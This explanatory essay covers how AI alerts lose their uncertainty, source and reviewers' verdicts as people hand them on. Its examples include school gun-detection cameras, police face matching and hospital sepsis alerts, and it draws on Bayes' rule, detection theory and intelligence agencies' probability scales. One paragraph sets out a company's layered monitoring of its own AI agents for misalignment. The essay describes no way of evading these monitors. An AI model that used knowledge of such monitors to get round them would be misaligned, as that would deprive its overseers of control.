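# How AI alerts lose their uncertainty, source and reviewers' verdicts between people, and how to keep them attached

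## How an AI alert passes from a machine to the person who acts

An AI alert is a message from a machine that something may need human attention. Software scans more material than people could watch, such as camera footage, number plates, patients' vital signs or chatbot conversations, and picks out the few items that resemble what it is designed to detect. It rarely acts on them itself. A police officer, nurse, head teacher or on-call engineer does that. Before the alert reaches them, other people usually review it, decide whether it deserves more attention, and pass it on in their own words.

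Each such transfer is a handoff, in which one person gives another both the information about a case and the responsibility for it. People shorten what they hand over, mostly for good reasons, but a shortened alert can lose how uncertain the machine's finding was, where the alert came from and what earlier reviewers decided. The person at the end may then treat as fact something that nobody earlier in the chain was very confident about.

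### Where such chains exist

Schools in the United States use software that searches camera footage for guns. When software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, raises an alert, the company's monitoring staff look at it first, then school security staff receive it, and school officials decide whether to involve the police (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026). In Baltimore County, Maryland, where the system runs on more than 7,000 cameras, the district's safety staff "validate or cancel" each alert and call the police only if they validate it (Baltimore County Public Schools, *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, 2025). Other administrators get the same notifications for awareness only. The chain can be shorter at VOLT, another vendor, where reviewers watch a few seconds of footage on either side of the incident and then decide whether to alert the school or the local authorities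 (Education Week, 2025).

*Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a UK government guide, describes two ways a possible face match reaches a British police officer. In a search after a crime, software compares a picture of an unknown person with custody photographs and lists the most similar faces. A trained operator decides whether any of them match, and an investigating officer then reviews the images alongside the other evidence. In live use, a camera system compares passers-by with a watchlist. An officer on the street receives the camera image and the watchlist picture and decides on the spot whether to approach the person.

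Number-plate readers work much like the live cameras, but they check plates against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles instead of the watchlist. Online platforms in the United States send reports of suspected child abuse material to a national clearing house, which passes them to police forces. Hospital software monitors test results and vital signs for early indications of conditions such as sepsis, and alerts a nurse, who may call a doctor.

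The newest alert chains monitor other AI systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers the company uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence. The first layer is activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal signals. They are followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response. Because software does much of the reviewing, the person who responds needs to know which earlier judgements came from people.

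### Detector, reviewer, dispatcher, responder

For all their differences, most of these chains have the same four roles.

The *detector* is the software that receives raw material and adds a number for how well the material fits the pattern. It often passes on only a picture, a time, a place and a label such as "firearm", which is much less than it computed.

The *first reviewer* receives that package and adds human judgement, such as recognising a theatre prop or knowing that a doctor often orders odd tests. The reviewer usually has only two buttons, forward or dismiss, and has to decide quickly. VOLT's chief executive, Dmitry Sokolowski, told Education Week that the company tries to make the judgement as unambiguous as possible so that reviewers can decide in a split second. That is sensible when the object may be a gun, but with only two buttons, a reviewer can't record that it is probably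 an umbrella but could still be a gun.

In Baltimore County, an alert that had passed one human review was still far from a confirmed emergency. Matthews reports that, according to Maryland's inspector general for education, Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software first flagged. Yet fewer than 1 percent of the alerts they sent on to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. The rest were not all errors, since some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

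The reviewer's message next goes to a *supervisor or dispatcher*, who often receives it without the footage. They add what the reviewer could not know, such as who is nearby, what else has happened that day, and how urgent the case is compared with others. Then they choose a category and send someone. The categories are coarse, so an incident log may have an entry for "person with weapon" but none for "software matched a shape, and a reviewer was unsure".

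The *responder* gets an instruction, perhaps a single sentence over a radio, and has to act on it. A careful dispatcher will ask for a read-back, in which the responder repeats the message so that the dispatcher can correct it. This catches errors such as a wrong platform number, but it cannot restore uncertainty that was never passed on to the dispatcher.

What the responder sees is often the first corroboration, meaning evidence that does not depend on the same machine output. By the time they see it, they may already have a weapon drawn or a syringe in hand. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available evidence, may also lead them to discount it.

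In practice, an alert can also go to several people at once. An alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County went to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department, The Baltimore Banner reports. Safety staff cancelled the alert, but armed police then handcuffed a student holding a bag of crisps. With that many recipients, an alert can travel by several routes, and any later correction has to reach people on each one.

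### What should travel with an alert

An alert should keep three things attached as it passes from the detector to the responder. *Uncertainty* is how likely the alert is to be true and how well supported that estimate is. *Provenance* is the record of what produced the alert, from which evidence, and who has checked it since. *Verdicts* are human reviewers' recorded decisions to confirm the alert, dismiss it or leave it undecided. A cancellation is the message telling recipients that a reviewer has dismissed the alert.

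These problems also arise outside AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules for analysts in American intelligence agencies, require something close to all three. Analysts must explain the uncertainty in their main judgements, describe the quality and credibility of their sources, and state whether a judgement departs from earlier published ones. They usually have time to write this down, whereas the people who relay an alert may have only a minute.

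In an invented example, camera software at a railway station searches for guns. At 17:42 it flags a long, dark object under a man's arm on platform 2.

| Who passes it on | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Software | "Object resembling long gun, score 0.71, camera 14, 17:42" | How often such alerts turn out to be true |
| Reviewer in a monitoring centre | "Possible long gun, platform 2, could be a tripod" | The score |
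| Station supervisor, by telephone | "Possible gunman on platform 2" | The tripod, and the fact that software raised the alert |
| Police dispatcher, by radio | "Man with a gun, platform 2, seen on CCTV" | The word "possible" |
| Officer, to a colleague | "Armed man, confirmed on camera" | Any sign of doubt |

Nobody in this chain lies, and each omission is easy to defend. The supervisor leaves out the tripod because a tripod is no reason to call the police. The dispatcher drops "possible" because officers will take care anyway. Even "confirmed" is an honest mistake. The officer knows that station staff check alerts before they call, so a call seems to imply that the check was positive, but the person who checked this alert wrote that the object could be a tripod.

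The wording also adds new claims. The software matched the shape of an object, but the third line refers to a gunman. "Seen on CCTV" suggests that someone saw a man carrying a gun, but the person who watched the short clip was unsure.

Suppose that at 17:45 a second station camera shows the man screwing a camera onto the object. The reviewer dismisses the alert, and the software sends a cancellation to everyone on the station's system, which does not include the police dispatcher. Suppose also that the station manager, who had received the original alert on a phone, rings the police separately. The dispatcher now has two calls about a gun on platform 2 and may well assume they come from two witnesses. A provenance record would show that both calls are based on the same few seconds of footage from camera 14.

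### The numbers behind an alert

The *score* is the number a model produces, before any cut-off, to show how strongly its input matches what the model is meant to detect. In the station example it was 0.71. The *threshold* is the score above which the system issues an alert. If the station had set it at 0.65, a score of 0.71 would produce an alert and 0.64 would not. Everyone after the detector typically learns only that the score exceeded the threshold, so they can't tell a score just above it from one far above it, and they don't hear about a score just below it.

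People choose where to set the threshold. *Police use of facial recognition* explains that, with live cameras, a lower threshold produces more possible matches and wrongly picks out more people, while a higher one misses more wanted people. In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm used by two police forces. At the forces' settings, it had an 89 percent chance of identifying a person on the watchlist. With 10,000 images on the watchlist, the chance of wrongly matching someone who wasn't on it was at most 1 in 6,000.

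An officer holding an alert needs a different figure, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of alerts that turn out to be true. If 2 of the station's last 100 gun alerts involved a gun, the positive predictive value of those alerts was 2 percent. This value depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how common the real thing is among everything the system examines, such as one traveller in a million carrying a rifle. When hardly anyone in a crowd is on a watchlist, most alerts can be wrong even at a rate of one wrong match in 6,000.

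People readily take a score of 0.71 to mean a 71 percent chance that the alert is real. They are right to do so only if the system has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the stated things happen. Of all the alerts to which a well-calibrated system gives 70 percent, about 70 in 100 are real. A single mistake is little evidence of poor calibration, since even a well-calibrated system is wrong in about a tenth of the cases to which it gives 90 percent. A system that is well calibrated in one setting may also be poorly calibrated in another. If the developers tuned the software on test footage in which guns were common, its probabilities will probably be too high on a platform where guns are almost unknown.

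The last distinction, between likelihood and analytic confidence, comes from intelligence work. *Likelihood* is how probable someone judges a claim to be, and *analytic confidence* is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement are. The station reviewer might judge a gun unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement because the only evidence is one blurred clip. People confuse the two so easily that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

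The difference between likelihood and confidence affects how people should respond to an alert. "Unlikely, low confidence" is a reason to find another camera angle before anyone does anything drastic, while "unlikely, high confidence" is a reason to stand down. A detector's score, even a well-calibrated one, gives at best the likelihood. The same 0.71 could come from a sharp image or a blurry one, and someone who sees only the number cannot tell which.

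### Two ways to be wrong

People in the chain can act on a false alert or fail to act on a true one. The handcuffing of the student at Kenwood shows the harm that acting on a false alert can do. Failing to act on a true one can do far more harm, which is harder to see beforehand because a true alert that nobody acts on is mixed in with all the false ones.

In September 2026 the Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge that February. Its central complaint is that the company did not notify the authorities about the shooter's chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit From British Columbia Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). OpenAI had flagged the shooter's conversations in June 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The province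 alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI's leaders overruled them. If so, the leaders received both the warning and the reviewers' opinion of it, and better handoffs would not have changed their decision. Better handoffs matter more when a reviewer judges an alert to be serious but that judgment doesn't reach the supervisor, who sees only one more routine alert among hundreds.

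A detector can also miss what it is meant to detect, and then there is no alert to pass on, however careful the people further down the chain are. A student injured in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that Omnilert's system was running and failed to detect the gunman's weapon, though Matthews notes that no court has established this.

The trade-off between the two errors arises at every handoff, not only where someone sets the threshold, because each reviewer who forwards or dismisses an alert applies their own threshold. If every reviewer insists on being fairly sure, true alerts get dismissed before they reach the responder. But if they all forward doubtful alerts to be safe, the decision falls to the responder, who has the least time and has usually seen the least evidence.

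Telling responders how uncertain an alert is has its own risk, since someone who reads "2 percent" may not hurry. But responders can usually choose something between a full response and none. An officer who knows that a reviewer suspected the object was a tripod can still walk onto platform 2 and look, keeping a hand near the holster without drawing the weapon.

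## What a yes-or-no alert leaves out

At the invented railway station, where the threshold is 0.65, a score of 0.66 and a score of 0.99 produce the same message.

The two cases can differ greatly. Suppose the station's software has raised 1,009 alerts, 9 of them for real weapons, and someone later sorts the alerts by score.

| Score | Real weapons | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 to 0.79 | 2 | 900 | 0.2% |
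| 0.80 to 0.94 | 3 | 99 | 2.9% |
| 0.95 and above | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| All alerts | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

An officer who hears only that there is an alert has to assume the same 0.9 percent chance every time. That estimate is right on average, but it is too high for most of the alerts and far too low for five of them. Experience with bare alerts would never show the officer which five to run towards. Forecasters lose accuracy in a similar way when they round their probabilities, but the loss is smaller.

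Software designers use thresholds for good reasons. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how signs of uncertainty move through software built around large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One part of such a system often produces a signal more detailed than the next part can use, so designers combine signals, cut them off at a threshold or express them in another form. According to the survey, a signal can also be adequate for one purpose but not for another. The station needs only scores that rank likelier cases higher to decide which clips a reviewer should watch first, but an officer deciding whether to draw a weapon needs to know how often such alerts are true.

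### Nine weapons in a thousand alerts

The totals in the table come from a calculation that works for any detector of rare things. Suppose the software makes 1,000,000 scans, and 10 of them contain a weapon. It detects 90 percent of the weapons, so it raises 9 true alerts. It also raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the other 999,990 scans, or about 1,000 false alerts. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are true, is about 9 in 1,009, or 0.9 percent.

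Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answer and makes it easy to add more evidence later. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the evidence turns up when the claim is true as when it is false. (This is "likelihood" in the statisticians' sense, not the intelligence analysts'.) Before any alert, the odds of a weapon in a given scan are about 1 to 100,000. An alert occurs in 90 percent of scans with a weapon and 0.1 percent of scans without one, so the likelihood ratio is 900. Multiplying the odds by 900 raises them to 900 to 100,000, or about 1 to 111. The alert is strong evidence, but a weapon was so improbable to begin with that it is still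 improbable.

A reviewer now watches the clips and confirms 95 percent of the true alerts and 2 percent of the false ones. A confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 2, or 47.5, and raises the odds that an alert is true to about 1 to 2.3. A dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 5 to 98 and lowers those odds to about 1 to 2,200.

| What the recipient knows | Real weapons | False alerts | Share true |
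|---|---|---|---|
| The software raised an alert | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| A reviewer confirmed it | 8.55 | 20 | 30% |
| A reviewer dismissed it | 0.45 | 980 | 0.05% |

The fractions of a weapon are averages over many batches of a million scans.

If the verdict is lost, dismissed and confirmed alerts both go back to a 0.9 percent chance. That is about 20 times too high for a dismissed alert and more than 30 times too low for a confirmed one. A recipient who assumes someone has confirmed the alert can make a much larger mistake, treating a 1 in 2,200 chance as nearly 1 in 3.

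The verdict can't get lost in this way if alerts reach the recipient only through the reviewer and the reviewer forwards only confirmed ones, because receiving an alert then means the reviewer confirmed it. The verdict can get lost this way only if alerts also travel by another route, such as the notifications that went to fifteen people at Kenwood High School.

Only 30 percent of even the confirmed alerts in this example are true, and that figure may be too high. The hypothetical reviewer discards 97 percent of alerts, about the same share as Omnilert's reviewers in Baltimore County, where fewer than 1 percent of the forwarded alerts required a call to the police. A lower base rate alone could explain a figure that small. If 1 scan in 10 million contained a weapon, instead of 1 in 100,000, only 0.4 percent of the alerts confirmed by the same software and reviewer would be true.

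A second reviewer probably adds little if both people watch the same blurred clip. An umbrella that fooled the first reviewer will probably fool the second, and then the chance of a weapon stays near 30 percent however many people agree. A second confirmation would raise the chance to 95 percent if the second reviewer also confirmed 95 percent of the true alerts and only 2 percent of the false ones that the first had let through, but those rates are unlikely to hold when both reviewers rely on the same clip.

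### What later people can't recover

Information theory, the mathematical study of messages, puts a limit on what anyone further down the chain can do about such losses. Call the truth about the weapon X, the detector's recording Y, and the message that someone writes from that recording Z. If the message depends on the truth only through the recording, the three form a chain, X → Y → Z, and the data processing inequality holds:

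*I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)*

The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Nobody can learn more about the weapon from the message than the recording contained. The two sides are equal only if the message keeps all the recording's information about whether there is a weapon.

The same inequality applies when a reviewer's verdict replaces the recording and a dispatcher's message replaces Z. In the worked example, the uncertainty about whether an alert is true is only 0.074 bits, because nearly all alerts are false. Knowing the verdict reduces it to 0.031 bits. A dispatcher's message that omits the verdict therefore loses information that would have removed nearly three-fifths of the uncertainty. The officer can't recover that information by thinking harder or by asking a colleague who received the same message.

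The theorem applies to any reviewer who has only the message, but real people can often look at something else. An officer who phones the monitoring centre and asks for the clip is going back to Y. One who walks onto the platform gets evidence about X that never passed through the camera software. A supervisor may know that a film crew has booked the platform that afternoon, which is also new information, though it doesn't restore anything the reviewer saw. But an officer who hears "man with a gun, platform 2" may not know there is a clip to ask for.

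Xia and colleagues similarly conclude that, in software, human oversight at the end can't restore a signal that was lost when one component passed its output to the next. In their example, an assistant answers staff questions about company rules. Someone asks whether a contractor can have an exception for buying a laptop, and the assistant finds rules that cover employees but hardly mention contractors. The system records that gap and uses it to decide whether to search again. Unless the system also shows them the gap, the person asking may read a fluent answer with no sign of how little supports it.

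The inequality sets an upper limit on what a recipient could learn, but they may learn less. A dispatcher with all the raw footage, for example, would have the most information but no time to use it. How people and organisations use the uncertainty that reaches them is one of five open research problems in the survey.

### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

Organisations were shortening messages long before they had detectors. In their book *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called the practice "uncertainty absorption". Someone draws conclusions from the raw material, and "the inferences, instead of the evidence itself, are then communicated" (quoted in Hansen and Borch, 2021, *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*). In March and Simon's example, somebody turns a stack of questionnaires into statistical tables,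 and everyone else in the organisation works from the tables.

Someone who receives a table of survey results can check whether its figures add up and agree with other reports. These checks are weak, because the figures can be consistent even if half the respondents misunderstood a question. March and Simon concluded that recipients mostly have to accept or reject such a message as it stands, judging it by how much they trust its source and what they know of the source's biases. Similarly, a police dispatcher who receives "possible gunman on platform 2" from a station supervisor knows whether the supervisor tends to exaggerate but can't see the object under the man's arm.

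Uncertainty absorption differs from the loss in the data processing inequality because the evidence may still exist. The questionnaires are in a cupboard and the clip is on a server, but a confident summary gives the recipient no reason to look at them. Some experts deliberately leave out their doubts. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that they fear an explicit statement of uncertainty would convey more precision than their evidence warrants. Decision-makers then have to guess how strong the evidence is, and may guess wrong.

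With machine learning, even the first person in the chain may not know how a conclusion was reached. Hansen and Borch drew on interviews with 182 people in finance, 45 of whom were applying machine learning to investment, trading or risk management. These models turned confusing market data into usable predictions, but often nobody could explain how a model had reached them, so uncertainty about the model replaced uncertainty about the market. Someone reviewing a gun alert is better off than these traders because they can look at the picture. A nurse who receives a sepsis score computed from dozens of measurements has much less to judge it by.

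Uncertainty absorption describes alert chains well, but it doesn't predict how much doubt will disappear at a given handoff or how often recipients will misjudge a source. Researchers often cite *Organizations* but have seldom tested its propositions. The finance interviews cover how practitioners understand their models, and they don't measure how often a shortened message misleads someone.

### People in a line who can say only yes or no

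Mathematicians have studied a simplified alert chain since the late 1960s. People in a line must decide between two possibilities, such as weapon or no weapon. Each has one private piece of evidence and hears a single yes or no from the person before. Each then passes a single yes or no to the next person, and the last answer is the group's decision.

Thomas Cover introduced the problem in 1969 with one person who keeps seeing evidence but can remember only their latest decision. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) surveys the field that grew out of this work. In the standard version, the two possibilities start out equally likely, the pieces of evidence are independent once the truth is fixed, and everyone knows how reliable the others are. Most of the discouraging results also require bounded evidence, meaning that there is a fixed limit on how strong any single observation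 can be.

Papastavrou and Athans (1989), in *Distributed Detection by a Large Team of Sensors in Tandem*, worked out a case in which each person's own evidence is right α times for every time it is wrong. They found that even with the best possible rules, an endless line of such people has an error rate of

*(0.5α + 1) / (α² + α + 1)*

If α is 9, each person working alone is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the endless line is wrong 6 percent. Whatever the value of α, the line's error rate is never less than half that of one person working alone.

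In a line of three people, the second says "weapon" only if the first said so and their own evidence agrees. The third says "weapon" if either the second said so or their own evidence points that way. The third person's answer is wrong 6.4 percent of the time, and adding more people to the line can lower that by at most 0.4 of a percentage point. If the three instead reported separately to a coordinator who took the majority view, the error would be 2.8 percent. With five people it would be under 1 percent.

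Papastavrou and Athans explain the limit this way. As the incoming verdict becomes more reliable, the next person's own evidence eventually can't outweigh it. That person then passes the verdict on regardless of what they saw, so their observation never reaches anyone else. Economists call a related pattern, in which people copy a series of earlier decisions, an information cascade.

*On Learning with Finite Memory* (Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis, 2012) proves that if the strength of each person's evidence is bounded and each person hears only the previous verdict, no set of rules can bring the error down to zero as the line grows. Koplowitz had earlier proved this for a narrower class of evidence. If each person hears the last two verdicts, the error can approach zero, but only if everyone follows a complicated scheme designed for the whole line. Even then, wrong verdicts may become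 rarer without ever stopping for good. The error doesn't approach zero if people try only to be right themselves, or if they also care about the accuracy of those after them.

Allowing more than two possible messages can also remove the limit. Papastavrou and Athans recount that Hellman, Cover and Koplowitz found schemes that need only one more possible message than there are answers to choose between, so three possible messages are enough for weapon or no weapon. The third message in such a scheme can be a code that everyone agreed on beforehand rather than an honest report of doubt, so these results don't prove that reviewers need an "unsure" button.

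The shape of an organisation also affects how likely it is to miss a real weapon. *Data Fusion Trees for Detection* (Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win, 2008) studies groups that branch like a tree, with many observers sending messages towards one person at the centre. If the number of handoffs between any observer and the centre stays below a fixed limit, the group can only grow wider, and its chance of a miss can fall exponentially as people join. In a single line, that chance falls much more slowly or stops falling altogether.

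### How far real reviewers fit the model

In the example with α at 9, the line has almost reached its limit by the third person, so the result for an endless line is still relevant to real alert chains, which have perhaps three to five people.

The assumption of even odds seems less realistic, since the odds of a weapon after an alert were 1 to 111, but Papastavrou and Athans note that their results still hold when some mistakes are worse than others. If the station regards a missed gun as 111 times as bad as a false alarm, that offsets the odds, and the formula applies to the harm from mistakes instead of their number. At any other ratio, a long line of people improves on one person by even less.

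The model is too optimistic because it assumes that each member brings independent evidence. A reviewer, a supervisor and a security manager may all look at the same few seconds from camera 14, and a coordinator who counts their votes would then gain far less than the fall from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. The model also assumes that members know exactly how reliable their predecessors are, but a dispatcher who takes a call from an unfamiliar station does not know how reliable the caller is.

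In other ways, people can do better than the theory predicts. A reviewer with two buttons can send only one bit, but a supervisor on the telephone can say "probably an umbrella, and I only saw it from behind". The theory fits the reviewer well, but it fits a telephone call only when the caller talks as if they could send only a yes or no, as the supervisor did when they heard about the tripod and reported a possible gunman.

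The limit also depends on how strong each person's own evidence can be. Cover showed that a line of people can reach the truth even with single yes-or-no messages if that strength has no upper bound. A blurred clip can give reviewers only weak evidence. An officer standing next to the man on platform 2 can see that the object has three legs and a camera on top, which is enough to overrule any number of earlier verdicts. Evidence that strong usually takes time to get, and waiting for it is dangerous if the gun is real.

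## Putting probability into words: lessons from intelligence analysis

When the station supervisor telephoned the police about a "possible gunman", the word "possible" could have meant one chance in two or one in a thousand, and the dispatcher could not tell which. Intelligence agencies have struggled with this problem since at least 1951, because their reports also go from people who have studied the evidence to people who must act without seeing it.

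### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated how likely the Soviet bloc was to invade Yugoslavia. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds this meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had overseen the drafting, put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. His answer startled the planners, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

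Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) reports that one had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between. They had all worked on the estimate and agreed to its wording. Their disagreement troubled Kent even more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, so the board might have been agreeing on wording for months without noticing that they meant different odds.

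A similar phrase misled President Kennedy in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, privately thought there was about a 30 percent chance that Cuban exiles landing at the Bay of Pigs could overthrow Fidel Castro. In writing, they told Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018).

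### Kent's scale and its opponents

Kent and a colleague on the board, Max Foster, set out to define such words. They began with 11 phrases and gave each its own odds, but soon decided that the evidence was rarely good enough for such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. So they started again, this time with the numbers rather than the phrases, and settled on five levels of probability.

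| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

They kept "possible" off the scale. Analysts were to use the word only for something important that was neither certain nor impossible, and only when they could not estimate the odds. They were never to add an adjective to it. "Serious possibility" broke that rule, because "serious" implies some level of odds without stating it.

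Other specialists had defined their terms just as carefully, but differently. Photo interpreters, who identified buildings and equipment in aerial pictures, used "possible" roughly where Kent would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain". Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's article, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

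Kent never persuaded the agencies to adopt the scale. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision and wanted to keep loose phrases such as "may well". Kent disliked their attitude but admitted they had one strong argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however hard the writer works to convey it.

### The American and British scales

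Both the United States and Britain now have official scales of the kind that Kent wanted. The American scale is in Directive 203, the analytic standards of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Analysts who express a likelihood in words must use one of two sets of seven terms. The British scale, the "probability yardstick", appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

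| American terms | Range | British terms | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely; probable | 55–75% |
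| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

The British scale has gaps between its ranges. Defence Intelligence (2023), the part of the Ministry of Defence that first developed the scale, explains that a continuous one would give a false impression of accuracy. But the gaps leave British analysts with no term for a chance of exactly 50%. The scale also includes "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban, although it gives the phrase a defined range.

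The same term can mean different probabilities in different countries or at different times. An American analyst would call a 42 percent chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility". David Omand, a visiting professor at King's College London, showed an earlier version of the yardstick in a 2010 talk, *Science advice and the management of risk in government and business*. That version used "realistic possibility" for 25 to 50 percent and "unlikely" for only 15 to 20 percent. It would have labelled a 30 percent chance a "realistic possibility", but the current table labels it "unlikely", so anyone who uses the current table to interpret an old report could misread it.

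British analysts rate analytic confidence separately from probability, as high, moderate or low, after considering their sources, how rigorously they examined them, and how complex or changeable the situation is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. American analysts should also identify developments that would change their minds.

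People still confuse likelihood with confidence, despite the American rule against putting both in one sentence. In January 2017, American agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. It included a scale of likelihood terms, but its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". As Friedman and colleagues point out, a reader will presumably take the first to mean a higher probability than the second. Confidence ratings then become a crude probability scale with three steps. The flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons had already used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University.

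### What readers take the words to mean

An official definition helps only if readers know it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this with 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia. Each person read eight sentences from American intelligence reports that included the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". For each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writer meant. One group saw only the words, while the other three could also see the official ranges, each group in a different way.

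The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent and the official range was 5 to 20 percent, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53 percent.

| Where the official range appeared | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
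| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box, when the reader pointed at the term | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

The overlap figures look worse than they should, because the measure penalises precise answers. An answer of 60 to 70 percent for "likely" is well within the official range of 55 to 80 percent but scores only 40 percent for overlap. Readers' best estimates are a fairer test, and they also favour brackets.

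The table did little good partly because readers seldom used it. Of those who had the link, 47 percent clicked on it, and they typically checked two of the eight sentences. David Budescu and colleagues found the same problem in similar experiments with sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has its own scale. Their readers opened the table about one time in eight. Wintle and colleagues report that in another study by Budescu's group, 21 percent of best estimates matched the official meaning when readers had no guide, 19 percent when they had a table and 30 percent when the numbers were in the text.

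The climate scale may have added to the confusion because its ranges overlap. "Likely" means any chance above 66 percent, which includes chances that also count as "very likely".

Unsurprisingly, people gave the right range when it was printed in front of them, but the experiment doesn't show that they would make better decisions with it. More surprisingly, nearly a fifth of best estimates still fell outside a range printed in the same sentence. Readers also disagreed more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about the two positive terms, which is a problem for alerts about rare dangers because most of them are very unlikely to be true.

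*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports experiments in which probability words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the reverse. A dispatcher who hears that a gun is "unlikely" may take it as advice to send nobody, although the reviewer meant only to describe the odds.

### How much accuracy the words cost

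Even if every reader knew the official scale, replacing a number with a word would lose some information. To measure the loss, Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from a 2011–2015 tournament in which 1,832 volunteers gave percentage chances for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. They rounded each forecast to the middle of the range that a word would cover and calculated how much less accurate it became.

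They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A 60 percent forecast scores 0.16 (0.4 squared) if the event happens and 0.36 (0.6 squared) if it doesn't. The table shows the average increase in error after rounding, for all forecasters and for "superforecasters", the top 2 percent of performers each year.

| Choices left after rounding | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
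|---|---|---|
| Seven, with the current American ranges | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven, all equally wide | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two, like "we judge that it will" or "won't" | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' figures are so high partly because their errors were small before rounding, and a few questions pushed up the averages. On the median question, rounding to two choices increased their error by 142 percent.

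For most forecasters, seven well-defined words are almost as good as percentages, while two choices are much worse. This is another reason to give reviewers of AI alerts more than two buttons. The width of each word's range also matters for alerts. If a seven-step scale has equal ranges, the lowest runs from 0 to 14 percent, so a 1 percent chance and a 13 percent chance get the same word. The current American scale has narrower ranges at the extremes, which prevents most of the loss in accuracy for superforecasters.

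These figures probably understate how much is lost in practice when analysts put probabilities into words. The calculation assumes that a reader who sees "likely" will think of the middle of the official range, but the experiments with the public show that many readers won't.

### The case against numbers

Intelligence agencies have mostly refused to give likelihoods as numbers instead of words. According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency did try putting percentages in two of its main series of reports in January 1976, but by 2015 the agency's guidance was that it "does not condone" percentages for expressing likelihood. British guidance is also to prefer words, on the grounds that most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data and a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise.

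Some practitioners think even the official ranges are too precise. In an essay for The Cipher Brief, a writer who has worked on thousands of assessments argues that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The tournament partly supports this, since switching from seven words to exact percentages improved most people's accuracy by less than 1 percent, though it helped the best forecasters more. The writer also complains that only a tiny share of those assessments used the official scale, which may matter more in practice.

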